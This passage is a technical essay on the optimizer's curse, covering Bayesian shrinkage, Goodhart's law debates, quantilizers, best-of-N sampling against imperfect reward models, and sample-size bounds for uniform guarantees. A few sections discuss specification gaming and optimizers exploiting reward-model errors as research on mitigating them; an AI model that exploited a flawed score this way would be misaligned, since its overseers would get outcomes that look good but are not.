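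For example, suppose the two actions are betting on heads and betting on tails for a fair coin. A correct bet has utility 1 and an incorrect bet has utility 0, so each action has expected utility 0.5. With one draw, the higher of the two estimates is always 1. It averages 0.75 with two or three draws, 0.69 with four, 0.54 with 100, and 0.504 with 10,000.

How fast the bias shrinks depends on how many actions are optimal. Kleywegt and Shapiro prove that for a finite set of actions, √n times the error of the estimated optimum converges to the maximum of several correlated normal variables, one for each optimal action. This limit has mean zero if only one action is optimal, but its mean is usually positive if several are, and the bias then shrinks only like 1/√n. They conclude that the bias tends to be larger in problems with many optimal or nearly optimal actions.

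### Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy

Smith and Winkler propose to treat the estimates as data about the true values. The analyst specifies a prior distribution for the true values and a distribution for the estimates given the true values, applies Bayes' rule, and picks the action with the highest posterior mean. In the simplest model, the true values are independent and normal with mean m and standard deviation τ, and the estimate for action a has an independent normal error with standard deviation σₐ. The revised estimate is then

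R(a) = m + [τ²/(τ² + σₐ²)] · (Û(a) − m)

The revision moves each estimate towards m, and moves noisy estimates further. Suppose m = 0.5 and τ = 0.1. An action with an estimate of 0.70 and a standard error of 0.2 gets a revised estimate of 0.54. An action with an estimate of 0.62 and a standard error of 0.01 stays at about 0.62 and wins. If all standard errors are equal, the revision lowers the forecast for the winner but doesn't change the ranking.

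*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) goes through the proof that the remedy works. In general, R(a) is the expected value of U(a) given all the estimates. Let k be the action with the highest R. Once the estimates are known, k is fixed, so

E[ U(k) − R(k) | estimates ] = R(k) − R(k) = 0

This holds for every possible set of estimates, so the average disappointment is zero. Choosing k also does at least as well on average as any other rule based on the same estimates. If another rule picks action b, the expected difference in true value is R(k) − R(b), which cannot be negative.

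The original estimates were also unbiased, in the sense that their errors average zero over possible runs for given true values. But the decision-maker knows the estimates, not the true values. The revised estimates are unbiased given what the decision-maker knows, and they remain unbiased after selection because the selection uses only that information.

The averages in this proof assume that the true values follow the prior. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* illustrates this with a very flat prior. The remedy then barely changes the estimates, yet the proof still rules out disappointment. This is because the analyst would hardly ever pick the wrong action if the true values were really that spread out, but if they are in fact close together, the disappointment returns. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*,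 note that Bayesian estimates may be especially sensitive to the prior when the same data are used both to select and to evaluate a treatment.

### Exact and approximate Bayesian agents

An agent that computes its posterior expectations exactly has no expected disappointment under its own beliefs. The proof is the same, with the data D in place of the estimates. The best action a\* depends only on D, and

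E[ u(a\*, θ) − U(a\*) | D ] = U(a\*) − U(a\*) = 0

This is true for any number of actions. The agent may still do worse than it expected if the prior or the model is wrong, but it cannot expect this.

The argument fails when there is numerical error. The agent then picks â and forecasts Û(â), but the expected utility of â under the posterior is U(â), which is lower on average if the estimates are unbiased. A commenter on Gelman's post was at first confused because the curse seemed to contradict the law of total expectation, by which conditional expectations average to the overall expectation. The commenter resolved this by pointing out that the analyst only estimates the conditional expectations by sampling, so the chosen option is itself random.

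A natural reply is that the agent should be Bayesian about its numerical errors as well. U(a) is a definite number that the agent has not worked out, and the agent can have probabilistic beliefs about it, as it can about a distant digit of π. Suppose the agent's prior for the vector of all true expected utilities is normal with mean m and covariance matrix K, and the numerical errors are normal with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. The revised estimates are

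R = m + K(K + Σ)⁻¹(Û − m)

If m, K and Σ are correct, the expected disappointment from choosing the highest entry of R is zero. Computing R takes only ordinary linear algebra, which adds almost no error.

The agent will have difficulty getting m, K and Σ. K describes, before any simulation, how much the true expected utilities vary and which actions have similar ones. With n independent draws, the entry of Σ for actions a and b is the posterior covariance of their utilities divided by n. These covariances are also unknown posterior expectations, and there are about N²/2 of them. If the agent estimates Σ from the draws it already has, it will miss some errors completely. For example, if the power plant doesn't overheat in any of the draws, the estimated standard error for running the plant is zero, so the formula doesn't revise the estimated expected utility of running it.

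The computation can also be large. With a million actions, each matrix has about 500 billion distinct entries, and a direct solution takes about 3 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. If evaluating one action on one draw takes 1,000 operations, evaluating all of them on 10,000 draws takes 10¹³. With the operations needed for the linear algebra, the agent could instead use about 33,000 times as many draws and make its errors about 180 times smaller (leaving aside the computation needed to produce the draws). The revision takes very little computation if errors are assumed independent and actions interchangeable, but neither assumption holds for an investor's portfolios.

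A wrong prior can leave much of the curse in place. Suppose a million actions are equally good, their errors are independent with standard deviation σ, and the agent believes that the true values also have a standard deviation of σ. The agent will halve each estimate's deviation from the mean, and the winner's revised estimate will still be 2.43σ too high. The agent could notice its mistake, because the estimates vary less than its prior implies. Smith and Winkler suggest a hierarchical prior, which lets the agent infer the distribution of true values from the estimates themselves. But most of the estimates may provide little information about the few extreme ones, which include the winner's.

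### Does Bayes beat Goodhart?

AI safety researchers have debated this question under the name of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once someone optimizes it. They call the part that comes purely from selecting on noise "regressional" Goodhart. Demski (2019), in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, retracts an earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning removes it. The post is about agents uncertain which utility function is right, but much of the argument applies to any approximate belief.

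Demski argues that a weighted mixture of imperfect approximations is still an imperfect approximation. At best, it withstands more optimization before it fails. The guarantee of no disappointment requires the agent's distribution to be correct, or at least to include the truth among its hypotheses. Demski would rather ask for calibration, meaning that no systematic correction based on the size of the estimates could improve them. If actions with estimates above 0.99 have usually turned out to be worth 0.5, a calibrated agent lowers those estimates. A Bayesian agent with a wrong prior might not. Calibration also has limits, because an agent learns it from experience and has little experience of extreme values.

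Demski also warns that a mixture only weakly protects any one hypothesis. If the true utility function has a weight below one half, the optimal action may sacrifice it completely for gains under the others. One commenter objects that this assumes utility is roughly linear in resources, and that the damage is limited if the true function falls steeply when something important is lost. Demski agrees that further assumptions could help but is unsure which ones to make.

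Another commenter argues that if a plan scores terribly under a plausible hypothesis, the agent would ask for more information before acting. Demski answers that gathering information takes resources, and that the agent may eventually be unable to tell the remaining hypotheses apart. It will then optimize the mixture of those hypotheses, and may find unusual plans that score very highly under most of them and terribly under one. This is a good objection to relying on the agent's caution, but it does not show that maximizing expected utility is wrong when the weights on the hypotheses are right, and Demski does not claim it does.

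The same commenter also asks why overestimates matter if the action with the highest score is still the best one. Demski concedes that distorting the scores with an increasing function just before the choice does not change which action is chosen. But distorted values can enter earlier steps, such as deciding whether to pay to keep a set of options open, as with the investor's fee.

The *AISC team report* (2023), from a project at the AI Safety Camp research programme, formalizes part of Demski's argument. It proves that an agent with ideal beliefs about its errors has no expected disappointment. An agent that only estimates these beliefs still maximizes an approximation of the ideal objective, so it faces the original problem again. The report calls this a "second-level Goodhart's law". Adding beliefs about those beliefs would produce a third level. The team suspects that extra layers do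 not help, because an agent that could improve its beliefs this way should have had better beliefs to begin with.

One of the team's examples shows how much the error model can matter. Each action's error is normal, with its own standard deviation drawn from an exponential distribution. As the estimate rises, the expected true value first rises and then falls back towards the prior mean, because a very high estimate probably comes from an action with a very large error. An agent that knows this picks an action with a moderately high estimate, while an agent that assumes the same standard deviation for every action picks the one with the highest estimate, even though that estimate is almost no evidence of the action's true value.

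A commenter on the team's report replies that wrong priors are a general problem in Bayesian statistics and often do not stop it from being useful, and suggests conservative priors that limit the possible damage. This reply is partly convincing for numerical error, because an agent can usually check an integral by computing it again with new draws, whereas it may have no way to check its beliefs about human values. The agent can also use simulation theory to predict roughly how the errors behave, at least for independent draws and bounded utilities. The second-level problem then depends mostly on how accurately the agent knows the errors of the few actions near the top, and it can run extra computation on those actions.

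## Why a small average error says little about the chosen action

When all errors are normal and of similar size, the overestimate of the chosen action grows only like √(2 ln N) with the number of actions N. A small average error alone does not guarantee this slow growth, because a few errors can still be very large. If those errors are overestimates, taking the maximum selects them.

### The largest error for a given average

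Let e(a) = |Û(a) − U(a)|, and let η be the mean of e(a) over N equally weighted actions. The errors then sum to Nη. None of them is negative, so no single error exceeds the sum:

e(â) ≤ Σ e(a) = Nη

The bound is exact when all the estimates are correct except one, which is too high by Nη and is the highest. With unequal weights γ(a), the same argument gives e(â) ≤ η/γ(â). When the actions form a continuum, as an investor's possible portfolios do, a single action usually has weight zero, and the average error does not bound the error of the chosen action.

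For example, suppose there are a million actions with utilities between 0 and 1, and the best is worth 0.9. An approximation gets every value right except for ten actions that are worth 0, which it values at 1. The average error is 10/1,000,000 = 0.00001. But those ten actions have the highest estimates, so the optimizer always picks one of them, and the regret is 0.9.

A user who tests the approximation on random actions will probably not notice the errors. If they compute the exact values of 1,000 random actions, they have about a 1% chance of including at least one of the ten. For a 95% chance, they would have to test about 260,000.

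The direction of the errors matters too. If the approximation instead undervalued ten good actions by 1, the average error would be the same, but the optimizer would pick another action. The regret would be small if one of the others was nearly as good.

With 10,000 independent draws, the expected average error is at most 0.005. For 200 actions, Nη is then already 1, so from there on this figure alone guarantees nothing about the chosen action. (Hoeffding's inequality does rule out most such extreme cases for independent draws, but it uses more information than the average error.)

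### Picking at random from the top actions

The user can get a better bound by giving up the maximum. Suppose they pick an action at random from a distribution π, and π never gives an action more than 1/q times its reference weight: π(a) ≤ γ(a)/q. The expected error of the action they pick is then

Σ π(a) e(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(a) e(a) = η/q

Always picking the same one of N equally weighted actions requires q = 1/N, which gives Nη again.

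Jessica Taylor used this inequality to design the quantilizer, a decision rule that ranks actions by estimated utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to the reference weights. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2015) states the guarantee for harms that the utility function leaves out, such as a market crash caused by a stock-trading program. The expected harm when picking from the top 10% is at most ten times the expected harm under the reference distribution, and for the top 1% it is at most a hundred times. The inequality holds for any quantity that is never negative, so it also covers numerical errors.

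A quantilizer is also the best rule for a user who knows only the average error. If errors can have any size, the worst case puts all the error on the action with the highest ratio π(a)/γ(a). The guaranteed utility is then the average estimate under π minus η times that ratio. For a given limit 1/q on the ratio, the average estimate is highest when the actions with the highest estimates get as much probability as the limit allows.

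In the example with a million actions, suppose the correct values are spread evenly between 0 and 0.9. A quantilizer that picks from the top 0.5% chooses among 5,000 actions, ten of them bad, and gets a true utility of about 0.896 on average, while the maximizer gets 0. The user does not have to find the bad actions. If the user tests 1,000 random actions and finds no errors, the average error is at most 0.003 with 95% confidence. Picking from the top 8% then guarantees an average utility of about 0.83.

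This works because there are many good actions. Suppose instead that one action is worth 0.9, the ten bad ones again appear to be worth 1, and all the others are worth 0.1. Then no choice of q gives an average utility above 0.1, so by being careful the user loses most of the value of the one good action.

MIRI lists further limits. The guarantee depends on the reference distribution, so it is of little use if ordinary actions are often very harmful. Quantilizers also do badly when decisions are repeated. Someone who picks from the top eighth twice can make a particular pair of actions 64 times as likely as under the reference distribution, and the expected harm can rise by the same factor if it depends on the combination.

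The average must also be taken over absolute errors. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, studies the weaker assumption that estimates exceed true values by at most k on average. Underestimates can then offset overestimates. If no action is underestimated by more than c, the quantilizer's average overestimate is at most k/q + c(1 − q)/q. With q = 0.01 and c = 1, the second term is 99, so the bound is useless for utilities between 0 and 1.

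Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the score available to the program differed from the true one. The quantilizers imitated only the human demonstrations with the best scores. In all three tasks, they did better on the true score than programs that maximized the flawed one. But in two tasks they did somewhat worse than a program that imitated all the demonstrations. One of these was a pinball game, the only task that met the conditions of the guarantee. In the third task, which involved a hopping robot, imitating the top 1% was substantially better than imitating everything. These results are stronger evidence against maximizing a flawed score than for choosing quantilizers over plain imitation.

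### More search with the same estimates

A user can also limit the density ratio by searching less. In the example with a million actions, an optimizer that searches only 1,000 random actions ends up with a bad one in about 1% of runs.

Developers of language models use a similar procedure called best-of-N sampling. The language model generates m answers, and the program returns the one that scores highest under a separate reward model. Any given answer is at most m times as likely to be returned as to appear in a single attempt, so m takes the place of 1/q. If the reward model has a root-mean-square error of ε on single attempts, its mean squared error on the returned answer is at most mε², and its expected error is at most √m · ε. With ε = 0.01, the latter bound is 0.1 for a hundred answers and 1 for ten thousand.

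Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a two-term bound on the regret. The first term falls as the number of answers, m, grows, because a larger set is more likely to contain a good answer. The second is √m · ε, and they construct cases in which the regret grows at this rate, apart from logarithmic factors. In one of their experiments, on school mathematics problems, accuracy first rose with the number of answers and then fell, while the selected answer's score kept rising.

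Huang and colleagues propose an alternative that picks answers at random, with probabilities that increase linearly with the score above a threshold. A separate parameter limits how far these probabilities can depart from the original ones. The guarantee therefore doesn't get worse when the user generates more answers. The errors here come from an imperfect reward model rather than approximate integration, but the bound on the winner's error uses only the average size of the errors, so it applies to both.

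### Averages over data sets

Users who check an approximate posterior often average over something other than actions. In simulation-based calibration, they average over data sets. They draw θ from the prior, simulate data from it, run the algorithm on those data and record the rank of the original θ among the posterior draws. If the algorithm is exact, the original θ and the draws have the same distribution given the data, so all ranks are equally common over many repetitions.

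An algorithm that ignores the data and returns the prior also passes this check, because the original θ is then another draw from the same prior. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, point out that earlier implementations could never detect this failure. They propose ranking quantities that depend on the data as well as on θ, and recommend the likelihood in particular. The θ that generated the data usually has a higher likelihood than other draws from the prior, so its rank is too high, which reveals the failure.

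Modrák and colleagues show that their version can in principle detect any error in the posterior, but detecting a rare failure can take a very large number of simulations. Suppose an algorithm is exact for 99% of data sets and omits the hottest 3% of the posterior for the rest. Among 1,000 simulated data sets, about ten are affected, and in each of these the true temperature has a 3% chance of falling in the omitted region. The expected number of ranks that reveal the error is therefore 0.3, and about three out of four checks contain none. If the power plant's real data are affected and the omitted region is where the plant overheats, the estimate for running it is 1 instead of 0.97. The operator keeps it running, with a regret of 0.02.

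### Averages over test points

Machine learning researchers more often compare approximations by their test log-likelihood. They set some data aside, compute the logarithm of the probability density that the approximation predicts for each held-out observation, and average the results. Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) give simple examples in *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?* where a worse approximation of the posterior gets a better score.

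In the first example from Deshpande and colleagues, 100 observations lie around a line with slope 1, and the noise increases along the line. The model wrongly assumes constant noise. The exact posterior's 95% interval for the slope is 0.63 to 1.07, and a variational approximation matches this posterior almost perfectly. When Deshpande and colleagues widened the approximation, the test log-likelihood rose because the wider predictions covered more of the data. The version with the highest score has an interval of −0.29 to 1.99 and gives a probability of about 7% that the slope is negative, whereas under the exact posterior this probability is practically zero. Someone who would act only if it was below 1% would therefore fail to act when their own model supports acting.

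The second example uses SWAG, an existing algorithm that fits a normal distribution to the path of an optimizer. The user has to choose a step size, and might do so by test log-likelihood. The data are 500 points around a curve, and the model fits a straight line to them. The exact interval for the slope is −1.96 to −1.79. Of the five step sizes tested, the one with the best test log-likelihood gave the worst approximation, with an interval of −4.46 to 0.74.

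This can happen even when the model is correct. In a third example, a correct model has only ten observations, and two of the widened approximations still score higher than the exact posterior. Deshpande and colleagues explain that test log-likelihood measures how close the predictions are to the process that generated the data. This differs from closeness to the exact posterior. The two nearly coincide when the model is correct and there is enough data, but in other cases an error in the computation can partly make up for an error in the model or a lack of data.

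Someone who only wants good forecasts could reasonably prefer the approximation with the higher test log-likelihood. Deshpande and colleagues accept this score as a possible measure of predictive performance, but they show that it can disagree with other measures. They fitted two linear models to 100,000 observations and tested them on 395,000 more. The model with the better log-likelihood (−1.389 against −1.420) had the larger root-mean-square error (1.025 against 1.000).

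Averaging over test points can also hide a rare error that matters for a decision. If the probability of overheating is 3% and an approximation puts it at 0.5%, the expected log-likelihood at that test point falls by 0.029 nats. If only one test point in a thousand is like this, the average falls by 0.00003. That is much smaller than the standard error in the comparison of the two linear models, which was 0.002 even with 395,000 test points.

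### Predicting outcomes separately or together

Most test scores also treat each outcome separately. A prediction of one outcome is called marginal, and a prediction of several outcomes together is called joint. Wen, Osband and colleagues (2021), in *From Predictions to Decisions*, give an example in which perfect marginal predictions lead to a bad choice. A service recommends two out of four films to a user, who is equally likely to be one of two types, and wants the user to enjoy at least one of the two. The table gives the probability that the user enjoys each film:

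| | Film 1 | Film 2 | Film 3 | Film 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First type | 1 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.5 |
| Second type | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.73 |
| Type unknown | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

The bottom row contains the marginal predictions, which favour films 3 and 4. If the service treats the outcomes as independent, it values this pair at 0.85 and films 1 and 2 at 0.75. But films 1 and 2 almost always include one that the user enjoys, while films 3 and 4 do so with probability 0.87, so choosing films 3 and 4 gives a regret of 0.13. The service estimated the four marginal expectations correctly, but the decision depends on the expectations for pairs of films, which it estimated incorrectly.

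Accurate joint predictions do limit the regret. Wen and colleagues prove that if utilities lie between 0 and 1 and depend only on the predicted outcomes, the expected regret is at most √(2d), where d is the expected KL divergence between the exact and the approximate joint predictions. Their proof uses Pinsker's inequality, which bounds the total variation distance, and so the error in any action's expected utility, by √(KL/2). The regret is at most twice this bound. To guarantee an expected regret of at most 0.02, d must be at most 0.0002 nats. But d is an average over data sets, so the guarantee does not cover the user's particular data set.

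Joint predictions matter even more when the decision-maker can learn from earlier choices. In a bandit problem, for example, someone repeatedly picks one of K actions and sees its reward. Wen and colleagues give an example in which all actions but one give a reward half the time, and the last gives a reward either always or never, with equal probability. It is best to try the last action first, because one attempt reveals whether it always or never gives a reward. But the marginal prediction is 0.5 for every action, so a method that uses only marginal predictions cannot distinguish the last action from the others and needs a number of attempts proportional to K to find it.

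*Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown* (Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek, 2018) used bandit problems to compare the approximate posteriors of Bayesian neural networks. In *The Neural Testbed*, Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) also measured joint predictions, and compared both marginal and joint scores with the results of decisions. They tuned seven methods on randomly generated classification problems with two inputs. The methods were almost equally good at marginal predictions, with accuracies from 79.0% to 79.6% and KL losses from 0.122 to 0.130, but their losses for joint predictions of ten outcomes ranged from 0.947 to 1.375.

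They then used six of the methods in bandit problems with 1,000 actions and 50,000 steps. (The seventh, a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, had the best joint predictions but was too slow.) At each step, the program drew one model from the approximate posterior and took the best action under that model. Total regret correlated strongly with the joint loss but not significantly with the marginal loss.

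The lack of correlation between marginal loss and regret is weak evidence because the marginal losses of these six methods barely varied, all lying between 0.128 and 0.130. The experiment shows that methods with nearly the same marginal scores can make decisions of very different quality, but not that large differences in marginal accuracy are harmless. Researchers also disagree about how often joint scores add information. Wen and colleagues cite an earlier paper by Wang, Sun and Grosse, which concluded that in practice marginal scores almost entirely determine joint ones. In the experiments of Osband and colleagues they clearly did not, although the size of the difference depended on the conditions. Osband and colleagues compared two methods that were identical except that one added a random function to represent prior uncertainty. The addition greatly improved joint predictions when there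 were few training data, and the advantage grew with the number of outcomes predicted together.

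## How the number of samples must grow with the set of actions

An optimizer's choice depends on the draws, so a user needs a uniform guarantee to trust the estimate for the chosen action. For a finite list of actions with utilities between 0 and 1, a uniform guarantee takes only moderately more draws than a pointwise one, even if the list is very long. For an infinite set of actions, it may take no extra draws, or no finite number may be enough, depending on how varied the utilities are as functions of θ.

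### The union bound

Take N actions and n independent draws from the posterior. For any one action a, Hoeffding's inequality gives

P( |Û(a) − U(a)| > ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

The uniform guarantee fails if at least one of the N estimates is off by more than ε. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, however the events depend on one another. Therefore

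P( for some a: |Û(a) − U(a)| > ε ) ≤ 2N exp(−2nε²)

The right-hand side equals δ when

n = ln(2N/δ) / (2ε²)

Statisticians call this argument the union bound. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05 it gives:

| Number of actions N | Sufficient number of draws |
|---|---|
| 1 | 18,400 |
| 1,000 | 53,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 87,500 |
| 10¹⁰⁰ | 1,170,000 |

At ε = 0.01, multiplying the number of actions by ten adds about 11,500 draws. Improving accuracy requires a much larger increase. Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.001 takes 100 times as many draws, while going from one action to 10¹⁰⁰ takes only 63 times as many. With 10,000 draws, the margin is 0.0136 for one action and 0.030 for a million.

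The user must fix the list of actions before making the draws, and N is the number of actions on that list. If an optimizer evaluates only a thousand actions but uses the estimates to choose which to evaluate next, N still includes every action it could have reached. The bound applies only to the number of draws, not to the computation needed to search the actions. Nobody can evaluate 10¹⁰⁰ actions one by one, so the user still needs an optimizer that exploits some structure in the problem.

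The argument requires only an error bound for each individual action, so it also works for Markov chains. With the inequality of Fan and colleagues, the number of steps is (1+λ)/(1−λ) times the number of independent draws. For a chain with λ = 0.99 that starts from the posterior, a million actions require 17.4 million steps.

The list of possible actions can become very long when each action is a plan with many steps. With K options at each of H steps, there are N = K^H plans, but ln N = H ln K grows only linearly in H. With ten options per step, each further step adds 11,500 draws, and a plan of 100 steps requires 1.17 million draws.

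This applies to plans that ignore observations. A plan that reacts to observations must specify a choice for every possible history. With two options and two possible observations at each step, a 20-step plan covers about a million histories. There are about 2 to the power of a million such plans, and the union bound gives 3.6 billion draws. For plans of this kind, ln N grows exponentially in H.

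### Why the logarithm is needed

Suppose θ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and each of N actions is a bet that a different binary digit of θ is 1, with utility 1 if the bet wins and 0 otherwise. The digits behave like independent tosses of a fair coin, so the estimates of expected utility from n draws have independent errors with standard deviation 0.5/√n. The largest of these N errors is about √(2 ln N) standard deviations, or √(ln N/(2n)). Reducing it to ε takes about ln N/(2ε²) draws. This number grows with N in the same way as the union bound.

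The logarithm affects regret as well. Suppose that one of the digits is 1 with probability 0.52, and the user doesn't know which. If there are two bets, 15,000 draws are enough to pick the better one in 99.97% of runs. If there are a million, the same number of draws finds the best one in only about half of runs. These rates come from betting on the digit with the most ones. No other rule based on the draws alone would do better, because that digit is the most likely to be the favourable one.

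If the user can bet on any of the infinitely many digits, more draws do not reduce the largest error across the bets. A given digit equals 1 in all n draws with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so among infinitely many digits, at least one almost surely does. The estimated value of the bet on that digit is 1, but its true value is 0.5. A uniform guarantee can therefore be impossible even with a single unknown.

The union bound is loose when actions have nearly identical utilities. The errors for these actions are also nearly identical, but the bound adds up their failure probabilities as if the failures never coincided.

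### Sample average approximation and continuous actions

One way to exploit this resemblance is to bound the regret directly. Kleywegt and Shapiro apply the union bound to sample average approximation and prove that the probability of a choice with regret above ε falls exponentially in n. But they concede that nobody can calculate the rate before solving the problem. Shapiro reports a more explicit result from their later paper with Homem-de-Mello. In terms of utilities, the sufficient number of draws is

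n ≥ 3σ²/(ε − η)² · ln(N/δ)

With this many draws, the probability is at least 1 − δ that every action whose estimate is within η of the highest has regret of at most ε. Here σ² is the largest variance, among actions with regret above ε, of the difference between the action's utility and that of a best action.

If all actions share the same draws, an error common to all of them cancels in this difference. If the differences have standard deviations of at most 0.2, the formula gives about 5,000 draws for a million actions and a regret of at most 0.02, whereas the union bound gives 87,500. If the differences have a standard deviation of 1, the largest possible for utilities between 0 and 1, the formula gives 126,000. Shapiro considers the formula too conservative for most practical calculations and values it mainly for showing that the number of draws grows with the logarithm of N.

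The variance can matter much more than the number of actions. Kleywegt and Shapiro construct a problem with only three actions in which the optimizer needs arbitrarily many draws, because a rare event brings very large gains or losses.

Shapiro extends the result to continuous actions by means of a grid. Suppose an action consists of m numbers, such as the amounts invested in m assets, and the set of actions has diameter D. About (D/ν)^m grid points are enough to have one within distance ν of every action. (The smallest number of balls of radius ν that cover a set is its covering number.) Suppose also that expected utility changes by at most L per unit of distance. Shapiro sets ν = (ε − η)/(2L), so that moving to the nearest grid point costs at most half of the permitted loss, and applies the finite bound to the grid with the other half. The result is

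n ≥ 12σ²/(ε − η)² · [ m ln( 2DL/(ε − η) ) + ln(1/δ) ]

In Shapiro's paper, the denominator inside the logarithm is squared, but substituting ν into D/ν gives a denominator to the first power. The slip can nearly double the number of draws. With DL = 1, η = 0 and ε = 0.02, it raises the logarithm from 4.6 to 8.5.

The number of draws therefore grows linearly with the number of dimensions m. With σ = 0.2 and the other values as before, ten dimensions require about 59,000 draws, a hundred require 556,000 and a thousand require 5.5 million. Liu and Tong (2024), in *Metric Entropy-Free Sample Complexity Bounds for Sample Average Approximation*, show that convex problems can often avoid the factor of m.

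Takeno applies both the finite and the continuous argument to one algorithm, which picks experiments to find where an unknown function is highest. The algorithm scores a candidate experiment by the standard deviation that the function's value at the optimum would still have after the experiment, averaged over n posterior draws of the optimum's location. The scores lie between 0 and 1, so the union bound widens the margin from √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) for one candidate to √(ln(2N/δ)/(2n)) for N candidates. One group of Takeno's test problems has 10,000 candidates on a four-dimensional grid. With δ = 0.05 there, the uniform guarantee needs 3.5 times as many draws as the pointwise one for the same margin.

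For a continuum of candidates, Takeno first bounds the score's rate of change by the model's smoothness constant divided by twice the standard deviation of the experimental noise. A grid argument then gives a uniform error of order √(ln n/n), where ln n replaces ln N because the grid must become finer as the error on it shrinks. The theorem assumes exact posterior draws, but the implemented algorithm draws from an approximation.

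### Infinitely many actions at no extra cost

Suppose the power plant's operator can install more cooling, choosing from a continuum of levels. Level t raises the critical temperature to t at a known cost c(t), so its utility is 1 − c(t) if the temperature θ is at most t, and −c(t) otherwise. For a given θ, the utility jumps at t = θ, so a grid argument that requires the utility to change gradually with t for every sampled θ does not apply.

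The cost is known exactly, so the only error is in the estimated probability that θ ≤ t. Write F(t) for this probability and F̂(t) for the fraction of draws with θ ≤ t. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, with the constant that Massart proved in 1990, gives

P( for some t: |F̂(t) − F(t)| > ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

This is exactly Hoeffding's bound for one action. *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (2025) writes it as a confidence band of ±√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) around F̂. So 18,400 draws are enough to estimate all cooling levels to within 0.01 with 95% probability.

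*A short proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality* (Reeve, 2024) helps to explain why the extra actions require no extra samples. For each t, Reeve defines a positive quantity that is large when too many draws lie below t. Its mean is 1 at every t, so the probability that it reaches 1/δ at a given t is at most δ. As t decreases, the quantity's expected next value always equals its current value, like a gambler's wealth in a fair game. Doob's inequality, a standard result about fair games, therefore gives the same bound on the probability that the quantity reaches 1/δ at some t.

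Reeve also gives tighter bounds for parts of the line, such as the cooling levels at which the probability of overheating is at most 1%. With 10,000 draws, there is a 95% probability that none of the estimates for these levels is more than 0.0023 below the true probability of overheating. When all levels are included, this margin is 0.0122.

### When smoothness is not enough

The binary digits and the cooling levels both depend on a single unknown, but only the cooling levels have a uniform guarantee. One difference is that the utilities of bets on later digits change more rapidly with θ. However, even smooth utilities are hard to estimate together when there are more than a few unknowns.

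Suppose the actions include every 1-Lipschitz utility, meaning every utility whose values at any two points θ differ by no more than the distance between those points. The largest error over these utilities equals the Wasserstein distance between the draws and the posterior, which is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Weed and Bach (2017), in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures*, recount Dudley's 1968 result that if θ has d ≥ 3 dimensions and its posterior has a density on a bounded region, this error shrinks only like n^(−1/d), where n is the number of draws.

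To see why, let u(θ) be the distance from θ to the nearest draw. This utility is 1-Lipschitz and equals zero at every draw, so its estimate is zero, but its true expectation is the average distance from a new θ to the nearest draw. In many dimensions this distance is large, even with many draws. Suppose θ is uniformly distributed over a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and distance means the largest difference in any coordinate. Then at most a fraction (2r)^d of the cube lies within distance r of any given draw. With d = 100 and a million draws, the true expectation is therefore at least 0.43.

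For ten unknowns, the same calculation shows that reducing the largest error to 0.01 takes at least 4 × 10¹⁶ draws. For three unknowns, explicit constants by Fournier (2022), in *Convergence of the empirical measure in expected Wasserstein distance*, imply that 51 million draws are enough to reduce the largest error, averaged over runs, to 0.01. Neither choosing better points nor using a Markov chain would remove the problem, because Weed and Bach's lower bound on the rate holds for any distribution on n points. Fournier and Guillin (2013), in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*, extend their upper bounds to Markov chains.

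The slow rate is less of a problem than it seems, for two reasons. First, Weed and Bach show that the rate depends on the intrinsic dimension of the distribution, so a posterior over a thousand unknowns that is concentrated on a three-dimensional surface has the rate for d = 3. Second, few users have every Lipschitz utility among their actions. An investor with ten assets has a ten-dimensional set of actions, so the linear growth in Shapiro's bound applies. The slow rate therefore limits only guarantees that rely on smoothness in θ alone.

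If the actions include every utility between 0 and 1, the largest error is the total variation distance between the draws and the posterior, which is always 1 for a continuous posterior. The utility that is 0 at the draws and 1 everywhere else has this error. The table compares these classes, with δ = 0.05 where it applies:

| Utilities to estimate together | Largest error with n draws | Draws for an error of 0.01 |
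|---|---|---|
| All thresholds on one unknown | at most √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) | 18,400 |
| All 1-Lipschitz functions of ten unknowns | of order n^(−1/10) | at least 4 × 10¹⁶ for a uniform posterior |
| All functions between 0 and 1 | 1 | no number is enough |

### Decisions in several stages

A problem similar to the one with the class of all bounded functions arises in practice when an investor can adjust a portfolio after seeing some of the returns. Suppose the investor buys now, sees the first month's returns, rebalances, and then sees the second month's. A fixed rule, such as selling half of any fund that has lost 10%, is an ordinary action, and the investor can estimate its value from simulated two-month histories. But if the optimization is over all rules, the amount to sell can be any function of the first month's returns.

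With continuous returns, no two simulated histories have the same first month. The optimizer can therefore fit a separate response to each history's second-month return. Shapiro explains that as the number of histories grows, direct sampling converges to the solution of a different problem, in which the investor learns all future returns right after the first decision.

To get the right answer in the limit, the investor needs conditional sampling, which simulates many second months for each simulated first month. With 1,000 draws per period, two periods take a million histories and three take a billion. Shapiro warns that the number of histories may grow exponentially with the number of stages. In a two-stage problem, the decision-maker makes one decision in advance and one correction after learning everything. *On complexity of stochastic programming problems* (2004) argues that sampling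 can solve linear problems of this kind with reasonable accuracy, but that multistage problems are intractable in general.

The investor can avoid conditional sampling by allowing only a limited family of rules, such as those with a few adjustable thresholds. The union bound or a grid argument may then apply to whole histories. The guarantee covers the best rule in the family, which may be worse than the best rule overall.

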